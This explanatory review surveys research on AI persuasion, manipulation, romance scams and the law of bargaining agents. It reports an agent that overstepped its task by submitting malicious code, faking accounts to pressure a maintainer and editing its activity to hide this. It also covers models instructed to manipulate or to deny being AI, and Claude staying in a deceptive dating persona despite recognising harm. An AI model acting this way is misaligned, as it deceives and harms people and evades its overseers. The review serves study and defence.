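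Most of the effect on opinions faded. When researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough that it could be chance. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating £1.

The contest's design may also have favored the AI. The researchers prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, to keep AI-written messages out of the human conversations. All the partners were strangers, and a person may be more persuasive with someone who already trusts them. No professional negotiators or salespeople took part, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such professionals might do better.

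### Manipulating more without persuading more

These experiments measured how much people changed, regardless of the persuader's methods. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the methods separately, in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, money or health.

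The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal under two sets of instructions. In one, they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as guilt, fear, false promises or false urgency. In the other, they told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A third group of participants read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to the model.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not clearly differ in how often they changed people's minds or got them to sign a petition. Both did better than the cards. The researchers conclude that tests should measure how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds.

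People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more in those where it maligned a group or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting.

In the money task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one of them. After settling on a split, they received what seemed to be a real $1 bonus, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy for a chance to double it. People who had talked to the model were more likely than those who had read the cards to switch to the fund it favoured and to stake their bonus. Instructing the model to manipulate people made no clear difference to either result. It only affected people who had been neutral or already leaned towards the favoured fund, making them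 more likely to lean further towards it.

The effects were largest for finance, smaller for policy and smallest for health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investments, so the larger effect may not mean that people are especially easy to manipulate about them. Staking the bonus may also reflect a person's confidence in their decision rather than a change caused by the AI. The funds were fictional, and nobody could lose real savings. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in nearly every comparison, so a test in one country is a poor guide to results in another.

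Like the count of techniques, software that looks for manipulative language may not show how much people are persuaded. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some versions of the model had a hidden incentive, such as promoting paid mental-health apps or encouraging people to invest more. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for measuring manipulation, and the scores did not track how much people's beliefs had changed. A company could therefore find few guilt trips in its selling agent's transcripts even if the agent moves many customers against their interests.

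### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, people were paid to discuss the AI's topic with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get used to it.

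For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

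One open conversation moved opinions by about 0.49 points on a five-point scale (0.36 standard deviations), while eight weeks of covert argument moved them by about 0.05 points (0.034 standard deviations). The researchers also estimated how people would have voted on a monthly payment of $1,500. The open conversation shifted the estimated vote by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments shifted it by 1 percentage point, which could be chance.

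After five weeks, only a third of participants had encountered the argument, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it connects to many everyday questions. They then added suggested topics and a news story about the economy to the assistant's home page, and the share rose to 60%. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The arguments also had little effect on people who did encounter them, with an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The passages naming basic income had a median length of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also explains some of the difference, since people rated their views straight after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert argument. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the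 24 hours before rating their views, the estimated effect on those who received one was 0.14 standard deviations. This comparison is less reliable because these people may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to timing.

Covert persuasion worked better when the conversation was about the topic on which the assistant was trying to change opinions. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the effect remained three weeks later.

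People who received the covert arguments rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they didn't use it less during the experiment. A company that argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but more of them would notice. Velez and colleagues point out that their assistant was deliberately restrained and that they changed only its instructions, so a determined company might train a more persuasive model.

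### Does laboratory persuasion reach the world?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to real politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what we would expect if the ads had won over many voters late in the campaign. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations gained a real audience.

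The election result is weak evidence about conversational AI. Even an AI-made ad can't respond to a voter's objections, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Successful covert operations would also be the least likely to be reported.

When a campaign uses a chatbot to text voters, the number who reply matters much more than the chatbot's skill. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that reply rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in the field experiment, a shift of 21 percentage points would gain the campaign only about 360 votes.

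Simon makes the same argument about attention and cites an estimate that persuading a voter with AI costs $48–75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the gap between the cost of running a chatbot and a canvasser's wages.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. His best guess is that AI is, overall, more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional. He thinks the donation result is overstated, because giving away part of a £1 bonus may be weak evidence of how people make larger decisions.

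Linch also describes contrary evidence from researchers in Zurich, who secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Nobody paid the forum's users to take part, so AI can persuade people outside a laboratory. But these users had come to hear opposing arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.

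The evidence on both sides fits the view that AI is very persuasive once someone is willing to read and answer long messages, but that most people rarely do this about politics. Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people use chatbots for more of their lives, and note that even a small effect could decide a close election.

### Bargaining with someone who is already listening

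In a negotiation, the counterpart has already chosen to talk about the thing the agent wants to influence, so the open conversation in the field experiment is a closer comparison than the eight weeks of covert argument. People could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it changed their minds anyway. A buyer who knows that a selling agent wants a sale may be no better protected. It also matters less that changes of opinion fade over months, because a buyer can accept an offer within minutes of being persuaded.

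Other differences should make people harder to persuade. A buyer who pays too much loses their own money, whereas participants lost nothing by changing their view on a policy. Buyers also expect sellers to exaggerate, and they can often check a price elsewhere. In an email negotiation, a person can take a day to reply, which reduces the advantage of an AI that answers in a second. Still, someone with little time may struggle to check 37 claims about a contract.

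Shopping experiments come closer to bargaining because people choose at once and receive something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five AI models.

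| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Chance alone would give 20%. The chat format made little difference until the researchers told the model to promote the sponsored books. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 15% did when it hid its intent.

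People did not seem to like the promoted books less. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of the book they had chosen, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Once participants learned about the experiment, about five percentage points fewer kept it in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

The same offer also shows how little was at stake. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet roughly two thirds of people preferred a dollar. Many of them may not have cared much which book they chose, and people probably resist more when choosing a car or signing a lease. The researchers didn't test whether the chatbot could get anyone to pay more for the same book.

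The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their success at steering people was more closely correlated with how they described the alternatives, which they loaded with caveats and warnings or covered in a few flat words. The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so they can't say whether these tactics caused the success. In bargaining, a selling agent could use the same approach to make a buyer's fallback option (BATNA) look worse.

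In the second-hand chair example, the buyer's $70 limit comes from a shop's price. The selling agent might mention that the shop takes weeks to deliver and makes returns difficult. If this makes the shop's offer seem $10 worse, the buyer will pay up to $80, and the midpoint with the seller's $40 limit rises from $55 to $60. The agent's claims could all be true. The buyer can protect themselves by checking with the shop, if they think to do so before agreeing.

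An agent can also steer someone with a question. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shopping assistant that asked a customer one question about their preferences, while a separate program that did not know which product was sponsored made the recommendation. When the assistant was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the program recommended the sponsored product 30 percentage points more often. A milder commercial instruction had no effect. An inspector who checked only the recommending program would have found nothing wrong with it. The customers were simulated and answered honestly, so real people might have mentioned what the question left out.

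The findings about quality, risk and alternatives seem most likely to carry over to bargaining, because a buyer often has to judge these from what the seller writes. There is less reason to expect that an agent could talk a person past a firm limit based on a price they can check. None of these experiments had people haggle over a price with their own money, and the most useful next test would have professional buyers do so.

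### What happens when the AI must be accurate

Since people can't reliably tell true claims from false ones, one defence is to require the AI to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information greatly reduced how well it promoted the theories, and later corrections reversed the persuasion. One of the models, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

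An accuracy rule should work less well in commerce, because a selling agent can usually find plenty of true things to say, while a conspiracy theory is difficult to defend using only true statements. The chatbots in the book experiment rarely invented facts. They relied mostly on emphasis, appeals to the person's tastes and faint praise for the alternatives, which the rule would allow. Instructing Gemini not to deceive anyone also did little to reduce its success in the investment task. An accuracy rule would still stop a seller from inventing a rival buyer, but it would do little to stop one from leaving out a product's faults.

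### Warning people during the conversation

The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment failed to protect people, perhaps because a label identifies the product but doesn't explain how the chatbot is promoting it. Warnings that respond to the conversation have worked better. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI, the warden, which reads each message and can privately advise the user but can't block anything.

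The 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help. In two of the decisions, the AI secretly tried to steer them toward a bad choice. In one scenario, an AI broker advised on three funds with different chances of a payoff, and the dishonest version promoted a fund that paid it a high fee. Across the scenarios, the manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The warden helped most in the investment scenario, where it cut the manipulative AI's success rate by 45 percentage points. In a hiring decision, the reduction was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

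The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment scenario, the warden sometimes treated honest advice to seek the best average return as manipulation, and encouraged people's existing worries about the worst case.

Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose someone deals with 1,000 agents, of which 50 are manipulative. At the rates in the experiment, a warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions and cause about 82. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a warden does more good than harm only when at least one agent in five is manipulative. One kind is often less harmful than the other, though. In a scenario about access to computer files, people with a warden often responded to an honest request by sharing a few files instead of a whole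 folder, which does very little harm. A buyer could also use a warden only for large purchases, where a bad decision is expensive.

A warden can be less capable than the AI it watches. The one in this experiment was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. In more than 16,000 simulated conversations, with other AI models playing the users, wardens cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. A company could therefore use an inexpensive model to watch over its negotiation agent as well as its staff.

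### Slowing down and arguing back

Another defence is for a platform to limit the length and speed of an agent's messages. In the contest with the debaters, the AI lost its advantage when it had to write short messages at a human pace. A person can do something similar by asking for the three most important points and checking those before replying. Such limits would not make the agent harmless, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

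People also lose some protection against persuasion when they don't argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

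That habit could cost people money in a negotiation, where arguing back often means making a counter-offer. It may not carry over, however, because people dividing money in groups of three offered less to players labelled AI, which does not suggest they were giving in. They could only propose divisions, while Tomaino's participants only exchanged opinions. A person who haggles with an agent does both, and might offer it a low price but still believe what it writes about the product. Telling buyers that the price is negotiable would remove one reason for staying silent, but a seller has little incentive to have its agent do so.

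## The romance-scam trial: building trust in order to defraud

In most of the persuasion experiments, an AI had a single conversation with a stranger. A romance scammer talks to the same person for weeks before asking for anything, so the request seems to come from a friend or partner. In the version called romance-baiting, the scammer then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment.

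In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI could take over this work. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these insiders, 115 had done low-level jobs, most because traffickers forced them to. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

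### Weeks of conversation before a request

Scam workers first contact large numbers of people and drop those who have little money or seem sceptical. They chat with the rest every day for weeks or months, posing as someone successful who cares about them. Once a victim trusts this person, a senior specialist takes over the chat and steers the victim to a fake investment platform, which shows false profits and later blocks withdrawals. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

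Most of the labour in a romance scam goes into friendly conversation with victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. This work is repetitive, scripted and almost entirely in writing, and a language model can keep up many such conversations at once in different languages.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed said they used ChatGPT daily. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. None described an AI running a whole relationship by itself. The insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than AI, and that bosses kept the final stage for their most skilled people because a mistake there would waste weeks of work.

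Cost may no longer be a barrier to romance scams. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) measured the cost of running them with AI agents in a simulated online environment. Very small models weren't capable enough, and frontier models' safeguards held. But mid-sized open models, which anyone can download, could run the scams and cut the cost by more than 90%.

Cheaper conversation would also make more people worth targeting. Suppose the weeks of chat cost $200 per person and one person in 50 pays. The scammers then need $10,000 from each person who pays to cover their labour. If the chat costs $20, they need only $1,000. People with modest savings, whom scammers now tend to drop, would then become profitable targets.

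### Seven days with two partners

To compare an AI with a human operator, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider networks. Of the 32 who began the main trial, 22 finished it. Each participant spent seven days texting two partners on WhatsApp, with at least 15 minutes a day for each partner. The researchers told participants that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to deny being an AI.

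The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a plan adapted from real scammers' playbooks but limited to friendship. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the request for money.

Participants then filled in standard trust questionnaires, and their answers showed more overall trust in the AI than in the human. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI's lead in perceived reliability was small enough that it could be chance. Participants also sent the AI 70–80% of their messages, and 46% installed the AI's app, while 18% installed the human's.

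Some participants briefly suspected the AI, but simple excuses satisfied nearly all of them. One asked the agent outright whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful. Cicero's excuses for its silences had also worked on Diplomacy players.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know the truth, but participants could only do this well if the conversations contained usable clues. A warning at the start that one partner might be an AI could have led participants to notice those clues sooner.

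### How much 22 people can show

The result on trust is stronger than one would expect from such a small sample, because every participant rated both partners. A generally trusting person would rate both highly, so differences in how trusting participants are largely cancel out when the two ratings are compared.

The app result is much weaker. The percentages correspond to about ten people installing the AI's app and four installing the human's. The gap would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, but not with any less overlap. The apps were also different kinds, since the human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some people may have found the productivity tool more useful.

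The human partners were university employees chatting as part of their ordinary jobs, not professional scammers. They had no months of practice and faced none of the threats that trafficked workers do, and the researchers accept that a real operator might do better. Some of the AI's advantage may have come from its constant attention, which a busy employee had little reason to match. But real scam workers have to divide their attention among many victims, so the AI might keep this advantage outside the trial.

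Participants had also agreed to keep talking, so the trial could not measure whether an AI would hold a stranger's interest through the first few messages, when many targets stop replying. Installing an app costs nothing, and people may have assumed that a university study would not let anyone harm them. Gressel and colleagues point out that their participants were probably better at spotting online deception than typical victims, which would make the AI's success more worrying.

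The trial is therefore good evidence that an AI can maintain a false identity for a week and win more trust than a briefly trained person, but weak evidence that an AI would get more money out of victims than an experienced fraudster would.

### Confirmed use and estimated harm in 2026

By 2026, direct evidence showed that AI was being used to carry on deceptive relationships with thousands of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company had stopped since December 2025, including scams. In one case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. The apps advertised only real people, but CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that three in four profiles were AI characters.

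凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) gives figures for two weeks in April 2026. More than 4,700 characters running on Claude chatted with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. The studio behind them paid real people to step in when a user wanted a video call. Users had to buy credits to keep chatting, so the studio earned money from the conversations and never needed to ask for one large sum.

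In a few of the conversations that Anthropic checked, users mentioned a serious illness or extreme distress. Claude recognised in its private reasoning that it might be harming them, but it stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave Apple and Google information about the apps. Anthropic could count the messages because its models had written them, but it published no figure for users' losses.

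*From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a group of ChatGPT accounts running a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. The accounts produced advertisements for a fake dating service, which pressured its users into tasks that required large payments. OpenAI could see the accounts' activity directly, but it estimated the number of victims, at hundreds a month. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes such cases as long-standing tactics with AI added.

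Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a former scam worker whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, told the Associated Press that he had four days to make each victim fall in love (Kinetz, 2026, *Four days to make victims fall in love*). He used software built on American companies' AI models and chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, while supervisors patrolled with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he contacted about 50,000 people in a month, only some of whom would have lost money.

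KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that national losses to romance scams rose 38% in 2025. That figure includes scams run entirely by people, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

### An agent that invented its own allies

In each of these cases a person had decided to deceive someone, but in July 2026 an AI agent did so without being told to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and had asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the agent instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes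 to accept.

The agent had first researched the project's maintainers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no resulting harm.

This agent used several fake strangers whose apparent agreement made its request look reasonable, whereas a romance scam relies on one fake friend whom the victim comes to trust. A selling agent could do the same by creating three fake rival bidders, each with its own account and messages. A buyer who doubts a seller's claim about another offer might believe it after hearing from the bidders themselves. A company can prevent this fairly easily by not letting its agent open accounts.

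Such behaviour was uncommon even in this test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, and that most of those actions came from one sustained effort. The institute had given the agent internet access, switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and not told it to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but the agent went beyond its task in some runs without this mistake too.

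The agent may have believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test and found that Mythos 5 often reached this conclusion for reasons that did not support it. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. An agent's belief that nobody real is involved is therefore a poor excuse for an attack, and a company can't rely on an agent to hold back just because it can recognise the harm.

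### Defences that can act before trust forms

A model's refusal is the earliest defence, since it can stop the first message. The frontier models' refusals in *Cheap Date?* are encouraging, but Claude had played thousands of dating characters only months before. Anthropic says its scam cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and not its strongest ones. The way an operator divides the work may matter too, because a model asked only to play a friendly character has a less obvious reason to refuse than one shown the whole scam. Refusals also can't stop a scammer who switches to an open model that doesn't refuse.

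Disclosure could also work early in the scam, because a person who knows they are talking to a machine is less likely to believe in a romance. But a fraudster will ignore any legal duty to disclose, so the model would have to reveal that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues tested three models that were instructed to pose as a person. They asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and the models did not reveal that they were AI in any of the 300 answers. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

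Platforms can scan messages for scams. The researchers tested three widely used filters on AI-written conversations, 250 of each kind. The romance conversations covered only the period before any request for money. The table shows the share of conversations each filter flagged.

| Conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
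| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Even the few romance-scam messages that were flagged were flagged by mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Tax scams contain threats that a filter can recognise, but romance scams consist of kind messages that would be harmless from anyone else. The researchers suggest that filters check whole conversations for rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. That should catch more scams, but the victim already trusts the scammer by the time money comes up.

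Account activity may reveal a scam earlier than messages do. Even if each conversation looks innocent, a dating platform can notice one operator running dozens of profiles, and an AI company can notice thousands of AI personas instructed to deny being machines. Neither method is reliable by itself. Scammers move promising targets to encrypted apps, where the platform can no longer see them, and an AI company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. In the case Anthropic found, the dating platform was itself the fraud, so its users depended on the AI company and the app stores to stop it.

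People can also check for themselves, but a video call no longer proves much. The Chinese studio hired people to appear on camera, and most of the insiders interviewed about AI said scammers used face-swapping software on brief calls.

### Defences at the point of payment

A payment delay works whichever model the scammer used and wherever the conversation took place. It gives the bank time to investigate and the victim time to ask someone else. It should help most against scams that depend on panic, such as a fake tax demand, because the panic may pass within a day. It should help less against romance scams, because the victim has trusted the scammer for weeks and the scammer can keep reassuring them throughout the delay.

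Victims often start with a small investment, see it grow and withdraw some real money, so a bank that questions only the later, larger transfer contradicts what they have seen. The bank could ask at the first payment to a new investment platform whether someone the customer has never met recommended it. Delaying large transfers would not help users of the fake dating apps, who paid by buying chat credits.

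Late intervention can still save a lot of money. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes Simon, a widower who lost $800,000 over a few months to a fictitious woman he met online. Stopping the payments halfway could have saved him hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mendoza and colleagues found that the United States lags behind some other countries in holding financial and social media companies responsible for scams. If banks and platforms had to cover part of the losses, both would have more reason to intervene, and platforms would have a reason to do so before any money moved.

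Scammers also target victims who have already paid. Another scammer contacted Simon and offered, for a fee, to connect him with the Secret Service to recover his money. OpenAI found people using ChatGPT accounts to pose as law firms and approach fraud victims.

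## Rules for agents that bargain and persuade: mandates, disclosure and bans

Romance fraud is a crime whether a person or an AI writes the messages, but the law is less clear about agents that bargain for lawful businesses. Suppose a furniture shop's agent is selling a used chair to a buyer who could get the same model elsewhere for $70. They would have settled on $55, but the agent invents a rival buyer, writing, "Another buyer has offered $63 and is waiting for my answer," and the real buyer pays $65. What the buyer can do about the extra $10 depends on who is responsible for what the agent says, what the agent had to disclose, and which kinds of persuasion the law forbids.

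### Who answers for an agent's deal

In the United States, the basic rule for contracts made by software comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. The Act treats the program as a tool, so its user has to honour the deal, just as a carmaker has to pay for parts that its stock-control system ordered automatically.

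The federal law on electronic signatures also requires the program's action to be "legally attributable" to the person it binds. When an agent exceeds its mandate, that can be disputed. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. The shop has done nothing wrong, so the user may have to pay and then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. That could be difficult, because the terms of early agent products disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and made users cover any resulting claims.

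The Act protects individuals from some of their own errors. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering chairs from a shop's agent can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report the error promptly, return the goods and have gained no benefit from them. No contract can remove this right, so shops have a good reason to add a confirmation step. But the right doesn't cover someone whose own agent ordered 11 chairs by mistake. They must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually gives less protection.

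In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot said Moffatt could fly at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

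The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. The airline relied on its contract terms but never submitted them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. The chatbot also gave wrong information about a fixed policy, whereas a bargaining agent can agree to terms that no policy contains.

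If courts apply the same reasoning to the chair, the shop is responsible for the invented buyer. Lying about a rival offer was already risky for human sellers. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord for inventing a higher offer from another tenant, in *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* The chair buyer could probably cancel the sale, but may struggle to get damages. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal described the usual measure of damages as the price paid minus the market value. The buyer paid $65 for a chair that costs $70 elsewhere, so by that measure they lost nothing. They would have to persuade a court to compare the price with the $55 they would otherwise have paid, and few people would sue over $10.

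### A signed mandate

Colliander reported in October 2026, relaying the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic has explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The *Financial Times* cited a person close to the company, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to the same source, the company was also considering how often an agent should consult its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

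A signed mandate would help settle later disputes about whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but it would help less in disputes with the counterpart. A human agent's deal can bind the principal even without permission, if the principal's own conduct made the agent's authority look real. A counterpart who knows about a limit can't rely on that appearance, but showing them the whole mandate would reveal the principal's reservation value. A sensible mandate would therefore have a public part, such as "may not commit without the owner's approval", and a private part containing the price limits.

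A written limit also doesn't stop an agent from overspending, but a payment system can. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes payment tools that let a user cap an agent's spending. A $70 cap would have blocked any higher price for the chair, but it would not have prevented the $10 loss.

How often an agent should check in with its principal depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose 2% of an agent's deals contain a serious mistake, the principal would spot half of these if asked, and each request takes attention worth $1. Asking then prevents one mistake per 100 deals, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $100. This would be true for any flat, but not for most used chairs. If frequent requests lead people to approve without reading, and they spot only one mistake in ten, the threshold rises to $500. Proskauer expects such inattention as people grow used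 to their tools. An agent that asks rarely may therefore protect its principal better than one that asks about everything.

### What an agent must disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI systems to identify themselves to people since 2 August 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amending law postponed other parts of the Act in July but kept that date. The only delay was for systems already on the market, which had until 2 December to start marking their output in a form that software can detect, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). That deadline has passed, so the whole article now applies.

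The duty to identify the agent falls on its provider, the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. A person who uses an agent to sell a bicycle doesn't have to add a notice, because the provider must build one in. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), agents that negotiate or conclude contracts must disclose that they are AI and for whom they act. The text of Article 50 does not include the second requirement, and the guidelines are not binding, so a provider could challenge that requirement in court.

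The notice must come no later than the first contact. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant". An agent must also identify itself whenever someone asks, which the models in the romance-scam study never did. Providers can skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious, which the Commission takes to mean that an average person would have almost no doubt. The Commission also suggests that agents carry verifiable credentials, for example in the EU's planned digital wallets, which could confirm their identity and authority. Such a credential could serve as the public part of a signed mandate. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

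Two exclusions matter for bargaining. Messages between agents don't need a notice if no person is meant to see them, so most of the messages in a market like Project Deal would be exempt. A message that an employee has properly reviewed and sent is also exempt, even if an AI wrote it. The Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure, but a regulator would find it hard to tell whether an employee reviewed a message carefully or just clicked to approve it. Companies have a motive to exploit that difficulty, given how much the AI label hurt players in the group-bargaining experiment.

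The United States has no general federal equivalent, and state laws differ in what triggers the duty to disclose. Maine's law, in force since September 2025, requires businesses to state clearly and conspicuously that a chatbot they use with consumers is not human if a reasonable consumer might think it is. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business making an ordinary sale must disclose its use of AI only if the consumer clearly asks, but stricter rules apply to sensitive matters such as financial or medical advice. California's 2019 law targets people who hide a bot's identity in order to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote, so a violation requires proof of intent.

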